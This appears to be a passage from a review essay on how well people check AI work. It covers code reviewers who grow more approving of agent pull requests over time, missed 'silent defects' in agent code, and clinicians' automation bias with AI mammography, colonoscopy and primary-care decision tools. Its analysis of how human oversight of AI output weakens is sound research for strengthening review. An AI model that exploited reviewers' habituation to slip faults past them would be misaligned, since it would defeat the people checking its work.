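Comments from an earlier reviewer can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing existing comments. The comments helped them find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI that points out one date-handling error may lead a person to look for others, so its comments don't necessarily narrow the search.

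There is still little newer experimental evidence on how many errors people catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests code review agents, warns against trusting AI reviews too much, citing an experiment with the same findings as Tufano's. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that gave them an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But starting with an AI review narrowed people's search in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

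### What is lost when nobody reads the code

Code review also spreads knowledge. When a colleague reads a change, at least two people know something about it, and one can fix it if the other is away. Osmani (2026), who also co-wrote the post about the Claude Code team, recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. If an agent writes a change, another agent reviews it and the classifier doesn't require human approval, perhaps nobody learns anything about the change.

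AI reviewers do little of the questioning and knowledge sharing that people do in code review. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge, for instance by pointing to an example elsewhere in the project. When people reviewed agents' code, 17% of their comments were attempts to understand it.

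In Newman and colleagues' survey, 50% of the developers asked agreed that review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer whose team now accepts an AI's approval as sufficient describes a similar loss. Reviewing had been one of the developer's favourite parts of the job and a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system.

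On the positive side, 71% of respondents in the same survey said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and only 14% disagreed. The developers Houck described had hoped for this shift. Some interviewees said AI made it possible by handling routine problems, but the growing volume of code also forces people to skip the details. The survey can't show whether reviewers who think about design catch more design errors. Those who no longer read the details may also find it harder to tell whether a design will work.

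People disagree about how much shared knowledge a team needs. According to InfoQ, Anthropic claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. No single engineer understood all of a large product before AI either, so this is less alarming than it sounds. An engineer can also ask an AI to explain unfamiliar code when a problem arises, which may be quicker than finding the colleague who wrote it.

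But code with parts that no one understands is very different from code that no one person understands in full. An AI that misunderstood code when it wrote it could confidently give a wrong explanation during an outage, and an engineer who had never read the code would have trouble noticing. Losing this understanding could also weaken later checks. To judge whether a change to a billing system does what customers need, a reviewer has to know how the system already works, and much of that knowledge came from earlier reviews. Reading less code now may therefore lower h in the formula for years, even if people later go back to checking every change.

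Revert rates would show little of this at first, because a team can rely for some time on what its members already know. Adams and colleagues consider the problem at Meta and describe the trade-off between speed and knowledge as currently favourable, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that the balance may shift as automation expands. They base this assessment on a network analysis that the paper doesn't present. Their argument is plausible for deletions of dead code, which teach a reviewer very little. It is much weaker for the Claude Code team, where AI also does most of the reading for new features.

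## Do people who review AI-written code stay attentive?

Meta and the Claude Code team accept some AI-written changes without human review, but most software teams still have a person approve them. That approval is of little use unless the person keeps looking for errors. The older experiments on complacency give some reason to doubt that reviewers will, but the volunteers in those experiments were watching gauges while doing other tasks. A code reviewer examines one change at a time and records the decision under their own name.

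Two studies from 2026 address the question directly. One followed reviewers for months but could not measure the quality of the code they approved. The other planted faults in the code so that every miss could be counted, but it covered only six short tasks per person.

### 400 reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records of pull requests that AI agents, chiefly GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, a total of 11,429 reviews.

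The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews were just comments, not rejections. The change was larger between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last, with approvals rising from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes falling from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to particular lines of code, fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

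Approval of human code fell while approval of agents' code rose. In January, reviewers in the same projects approved human pull requests 37.8% of the time and agents' 30.7% of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen. However, only 26 reviewers had enough data on agents' code to compare the same person across the two periods, so a change in who was reviewing could explain part of the difference.

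### Trust, overload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good and sensibly approved more of it. They may have been overloaded, so they took longer to get to changes and then approved them. Or they may have slipped into approving by habit.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably approve more of the agents' code out of habit, made worse by a growing workload. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many. The researchers argue that a reviewer who had merely gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments also depends on how many problems a reviewer finds. If the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would also approve more and comment less.

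The agents may well have improved, since their developers updated them during 2025. Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, but code can improve without getting shorter. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so this method can barely separate the two effects.

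A comparison across agents is more persuasive. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although all three agents could have improved at once. The comparison also includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Overload would explain the longer waits. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Some (13.4%) said they now reviewed the AI-written ones last. A reviewer with a long queue may also fall into habits more easily, so both explanations can be true.

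The records don't include a measure of code quality, so approvals may have risen because the code improved. If reviewers always approved the changes that were ready and no others, a rise of only 6.7 percentage points in the share of ready changes would explain the increase, which is easy to believe of AI agents in 2025. If quality stayed the same, nearly a fifth of the later approvals went to changes that the same people would once have held back. Yu and colleagues had no data on defects after merging and acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as the explanation. Their study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it can't show that more errors got through.

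*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, another analysis of GitHub records, seems to point the other way. It reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human pull requests. The analysis covers a later period and measures whether anyone reviewed a change, not how closely, so in the earlier formula c could have risen while h fell.

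Even that comparison depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

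### What reviewers wrote

Fading attention might also show up in the wording of comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same reviews. It shares its data and lead author with the earlier paper, so it can't independently confirm the rise in approval. It also describes approval of human code as having no clear trend, while the earlier paper described a decline.

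Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but ordinary text measures showed no sign that the comments became vaguer or more repetitive. That might have happened if reviewers were going through the motions. Variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of the words, the number of references to specific code and the share of comments asking for action all stayed roughly flat. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the beginning and 17.5 at the end.

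Sentence embeddings gave a different result. An embedding turns a comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of 342 reviewers, the researchers measured the distance between the average embedding of the early comments and that of the late ones. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each reviewer's comments. Reviewers' comments had therefore changed over time, but with no common direction across reviewers.

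This is weak evidence of inattention. Comments from the same week often concern the same feature, so early and late comments will differ more than shuffled ones even if the reviewer's attention hasn't changed. A program that used the embeddings to predict whether comments came from the later half of a reviewer's record scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure, while always predicting "later" scored 0.71. Yu and colleagues suggest using the embeddings to monitor reviewers for habituation, but this might mostly detect changes of subject. It would probably give little early warning either, because changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were.

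### Faults that the tests don't reveal

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the required tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a fault the tests missed, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants were using the agent themselves rather than reviewing a stranger's pull request, so they knew what the code was meant to do.

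Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The rate varied widely between tasks. In one, the program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In another, the program was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but a wrong comparison sign made it merge back-to-back classes too, and only 1 of 12 people fixed it. The 39% is an average over six faults the researchers chose, and six others could have given a very different figure.

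Most people who missed a defect had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. A participant could expose the refund fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence of this kind. In another five, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

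Skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### Confidence is a poor guide

In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, they were almost as confident when they missed a silent defect (4.12 on average) as when they resolved one (4.30). Average confidence was 4.08 on the class-times task, which almost everyone got wrong.

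Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 afterward), but they resolved 18 of 35 of these tasks afterward, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but those checks seem to have been better targeted. Learning about their mistakes may have helped people check better without making them much less confident, although practice could also explain the improvement.

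Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them rated themselves more thorough on the one they resolved, and one rated themselves less thorough. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Both findings are partly circular, because someone who finds a defect has to spend time fixing it and then has good reason to feel thorough.

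A team lead will therefore learn very little by asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" A better question is "What did you test, and what would have happened if the code were wrong?", because a reviewer who only reran the supplied example would have no good answer.

### Does a visible failure wake people up?

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. People may become alert after a failure and relax after a single success, but these results don't establish that.

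The numbers are too small to support that. Only six people contributed the 11 cases. Even if we treat the cases as independent, one success in 11 is consistent with a true rate as high as 41%, and 12 in 24 with a rate as low as 29%. The paper's overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure also implies 14 successes, but these two groups contain only 13. One more success would double the rate in the smaller group. The groups also faced different mixes of tasks. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but they had to estimate that difficulty from about 12 attempts per task.

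The size of the drop is also odd. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure sharpened their attention and the effect then wore off, they should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Chance or the particular six participants probably explain part of the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and people they interviewed beforehand described something similar. One had started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

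The experiment could overstate or understate how attentive people are at work. The agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, which should have made participants unusually suspicious, especially after they saw their first results. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### What developers say they do

In surveys, developers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. This paper and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* appear to draw on the same 239 practitioners.

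The practitioners were also less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it rather than a person, even when the automated tests passed. This held for all eight types of change in the survey. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 52.3% would probably accept a person's change and 19.7% would probably accept an AI's. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

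Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of what their agents wrote. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

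Careful reading of code didn't carry over to other approvals. Agents often ask permission mid-task to run a command or open a file, and a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code. Among developers who said they reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavier users might hear of more problems and see more requests.

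*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) combined observation with a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh. In the survey, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one of the developers had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug, though they have probably accepted such code from human colleagues too.

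The researchers also watched 14 developers, recruited separately, build an application with their usual AI tools. Some read every file. Others judged the program by what appeared on the screen without reading the code, and three couldn't find the relevant part when asked to explain or change something. One developer accepted code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the AI to produce it, a reason that wouldn't arise when checking a colleague's work.

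### Why stated and observed care differ

The surveys and *Habituation at the Gate* conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys compare how people treat AI-written and human code, while *Habituation at the Gate* compares how the same people review over time. A reviewer could ask more of an agent than of a colleague, but less than they asked of it six months ago. Review records also give the surveys some support. In Zhong and colleagues' data, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human code, although that could also mean the AI-written code had more problems.

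A more important reason is that demanding evidence is different from finding faults. Of the 200 practitioners who described how their reviewing had changed, 62.5% mentioned active checks such as running the code themselves. These accounts may well be true, but nearly everyone in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment made extra checks too, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Wu and colleagues found that 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, so many reviewers know about this weakness.

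People also tend to answer surveys by describing their rule for reviewing code, but how often they follow it depends on their workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. People rarely find out which faults they missed, so someone who remembers checking carefully and never heard of a problem will honestly report being a careful reviewer, just as the participants who missed defects reported being confident.

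Experiments that change only the label on code could show whether people treat AI's work differently. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Two smaller experiments did find differences. In one, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as a machine's. In the other, there was some increase in checking among the 28 participants when they knew that an AI had written the code.

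### What would settle the question

A decisive study would follow reviewers over a long period, as *Habituation at the Gate* did, and test them on known faults, as *Looks Fine to Me* did. Researchers could prepare a fixed set of faulty and sound changes, slip them into reviewers' queues at random times over several months, and remove the faulty ones before release. The quality of these planted changes would stay the same even if the agents improved. Researchers could then check whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults after a hundred agent pull requests than after ten. How often reviewers approved the sound changes would help show whether they had become worse at telling good code from bad or just more willing to approve everything.

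Labelling some of the planted changes as human work would show whether any decline was specific to AI. Varying queue length at random would help separate overload from habit. Earned trust is harder to isolate, because a reviewer who sensibly relaxes as an agent improves will also miss more planted faults. To judge whether relaxing was reasonable, the researchers would need new reviewers to check a random sample of the real changes approved early and late in the study. If faults were rarer in the later changes, checking less may have been a sensible use of time.

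The study would need about 360 planted faults early on and as many again later to have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 40% to 30%. *Looks Fine to Me* had only 71 in total, but a group the size of Yu and colleagues' 400 reviewers could reach that number with one early and one late fault each. The researchers could also ask reviewers how closely they had read each planted change, to compare each person's stated care with their observed care.

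An easier first step may be to use existing data. Rahman and colleagues invited some of their respondents from the same collection of agent pull requests that Yu and colleagues analysed. If any of those respondents agreed to have their answers matched with their public reviews, researchers could check whether those who say they demand more evidence from AI actually comment more and approve less often.

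## What do clinical studies show about checking alongside AI?

The studies of code reviewers could rarely measure how many faults the code contained. Medical researchers can often learn the equivalent number, because many of the cancers that screening misses cause symptoms later. They have also run randomised trials of AI checking, some with tens of thousands of patients. In the detection trials, clinicians with AI usually caught more than clinicians without it. In smaller experiments, AI made clinicians less accurate on the cases it got wrong.

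### AI in place of a second radiologist

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists, depending on how risky it looked, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

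*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that radiologists also did 44% less reading. Each scan got about 1.1 human readings instead of two. The AI in MASAI largely replaced a check that people were already doing, and detection still rose. This is a harder test than adding AI where nobody was checking. But the trial can't show how much AI would add to a neglected check, or whether two radiologists plus the AI would have found more cancers.

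Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening round. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* would mean only about 37 fewer interval cancers.

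Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The extra cancers also raised the detection rate, which the researchers calculated from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. By a rough calculation, the rate would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen.

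### AI as an extra reader

Other screening programmes have added AI without removing a radiologist. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two German radiologists read each of 15,356 women's scans without seeing the AI's results. Any scan that either radiologist or the AI flagged as suspicious then went to a meeting of radiologists. The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI added 10, an increase of 9.5%.

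Those ten cancers came with 149 more recalls for further tests, and the meeting had 61% more scans to discuss. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. If this AI had replaced both radiologists, it would have found slightly fewer cancers and missed some of the most dangerous ones.

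Adding AI in Germany raised detection by 9.5%, while largely replacing a reader with it in Sweden raised detection by 29%. The German radiologists had probably left less for the AI to find, because they were already recalling 4.5% of women, compared with about 2% under standard reading in Sweden. The Swedish radiologists also saw the AI's results as they read. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, advises against averaging such trials because they address different questions. In one of them, replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection very little. In another, in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

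The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. After a radiologist called a scan normal, a warning appeared if the AI had rated the scan highly suspicious, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist reading the same scan might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

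Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and radiologists recalled no more women. This was not a randomised trial, because radiologists chose when to use the AI, but the researchers adjusted for who read each scan and how suspicious the AI rated it. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. Like tennis officials with Hawk-Eye, these radiologists had to give their own judgement before the AI showed a different one. When it did, they kept their first judgement more than half of the time.

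### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Since no second doctor routinely watches, the software adds a check instead of replacing one. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

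*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about a fifth and cut the adenoma miss rate by 55%. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. Doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. A separate meta-analysis of seven trials found no significant effect on the miss rate for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer.

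The gain was smaller when a Chinese hospital made the software part of its routine. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 17,604 colonoscopies from before and after the change. Doctors found adenomas in 27.3% of patients before and 29.5% after, and advanced adenomas in 5.7% before and 5.6% after. Other things at the hospital may also have changed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial.

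Doctors in a trial know someone is measuring their performance, so they may respond to the software's marks more carefully than they would in routine work. The hospital's doctors may also have relaxed once the software was always on. The study can't separate these explanations. In either case, a hospital may not see the improvement found in the early trials.

### A safety net for busy clinicians

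Unlike radiologists and colonoscopists, who look for one kind of thing, staff in a primary care clinic have to deal with whatever problems patients bring, and often nobody checks their decisions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, relies mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks their records during each visit using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now long out of date.

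The first version, in 2024, worked only when a clinician clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians used it in 47% of consultations over three months. Busy people can skip an AI check they have to ask for as easily as any other check. The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record. It shows a green tick if all seems well, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and, for serious ones, a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

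*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the second version across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

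Errors were still common with the tool. The reported figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between the groups. The tool was therefore valuable mainly because errors were so common without it, as with the negligent team in the earlier table.

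### Whether clinicians heed the warnings

At first, clinicians largely ignored AI Consult. The tool ran silently for the comparison group, so Korom and colleagues could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

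The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% after these changes. The model was the same throughout, but in the first month Penda was also still improving its instructions and warning thresholds. Some obstacles were practical. A warning about a prescription did little good if the patient had already left for the pharmacy, and clinicians found it awkward to take back what they had just told someone.

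Clinicians with the tool also made fewer apparent mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits in which an initial check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's stayed between 45% and 50%. If they had been leaving the checking to the AI, the share should have risen. They may have learned from the warnings, but the same AI did the grading, so they may instead have learned to write notes that pass the AI's checks. The doctors' independent ratings support a real improvement in the finished records, but they can't show how good the first attempts were.

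*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial, tested whether AI improved patients' outcomes. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group; failures included persistent symptoms and needing emergency care. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also consistent with a small increase. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

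Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which makes the ratings weaker evidence that the clinicians themselves were thinking better. Care could also improve without a visible effect on outcomes. If doctors find treatment errors in about half of visits but only 2% of treatments fail within two weeks, most of those errors have no short-term consequences that such a trial could count.

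Reviewers examined 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered only 28% of these responses clinically justified. Most of these warnings deserved more attention than they got, unlike many older medication alerts, which clinicians were right to override. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice during the trial.

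The earlier study's safety reports included two deaths, and the AI had produced red warnings in both cases. One patient's clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the warnings. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen levels, treated in the study's first month, when red warnings didn't always appear. Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them.

Checking alongside AI depends on good warnings. Sánchez describes an older system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one patient at a time had no good way to notice how often it was wrong.

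### When the AI is wrong

Clinicians ignored much of AI Consult's good advice and followed its bad advice more often. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's first version and judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful. Clinicians' final records reflected that advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). After consulting the AI, clinicians reduced only 22% of the risks in their original notes.

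Clinicians may have appeared to prefer bad advice simply because they often changed nothing. They left their records unchanged in 62% of visits. The researchers re-examined the responses rated most harmful and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who changes nothing will seem to follow that kind of advice and to reject a helpful correction.

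An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised by Sánchez, gives a clearer measure of commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose the suggestions shown to the radiologists, who believed they came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
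|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The gap somewhat overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice probably raised the scores in the first column. Radiologists might also have taken more care if real patients had depended on their answers.

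AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening radiologists read 60 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, like those the students made when their flight aid failed to announce an event. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

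Teaching clinicians about AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. The researchers randomly gave some of them a language model's unaltered advice and others advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases. Those given the altered advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

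In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. People can also reject good advice. When 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but judging a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. It also wouldn't cover cancers the AI misses, because the radiologist has no marked spot to check.

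When an AI drafts replies to patients' messages and a clinician only has to approve them, the clinician may miss both mistakes and omissions. Omissions are harder to notice than a mistake such as a wrong dose, which is visible on the screen. A draft that fails to tell someone with chest pain to seek urgent help may still be correct in every sentence. The results from scan reading suggest that clinicians would overlook some of these omissions, but they can't show how many, because writing to a patient is a very different task.

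### How AI can help on average and still mislead

An AI can raise overall detection even if it makes clinicians much worse at catching the cases it misses, as long as those cases are rare enough. Suppose an AI flags 89% of cancers, as the German third reader did, and radiologists' detection falls by 32 percentage points on the other 11%, as in the eye-tracking study. That drop lowers overall detection by about 3.5 points. Overall detection still rises if the AI improves radiologists' detection of the cancers it flags by more than about four points.

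MASAI compared two complete ways of screening, so its 6.7-point gain already includes any harm from radiologists trusting the AI too much. But even if the programme as a whole finds more cancers, a woman whose cancer the AI misses may have been safer with two radiologists.

The large German study shows some evidence of both effects. Besides giving warnings, the AI tagged over half of scans as normal before a radiologist read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI classified as normal. In the control group, where radiologists didn't see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

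Radiologists may have missed those 16 or so cancers because they looked more quickly. But they chose which scans to read with AI, so the groups were not strictly comparable, and a difference of this size could just about be chance. If the difference is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted the AI's warnings.

Radiologists also have an understandable reason to hurry through scans tagged normal, where they rarely find cancer. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would spend about 170 hours on these scans for every cancer they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

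### What planted errors exaggerate and what they hide

Experiments with planted errors are a poor guide to how much harm AI does in everyday work. In Dratsch and colleagues' main set of scans, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 60 percentage points, or 18 points averaged across all the scans. If only 2% of suggestions had been wrong, the same 60-point drop would have lowered their overall accuracy by about 1.2 points. Even if they had followed every wrong suggestion, their overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.6 points.

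But the same experiments may make clinicians look more alert than they are at work, because people who expect to find something look harder, or at least flag more scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which half of the 758 scans showed cancer. Radiologists without AI detected 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had detected 61% of the same cancers and cleared 98% of the same healthy women.

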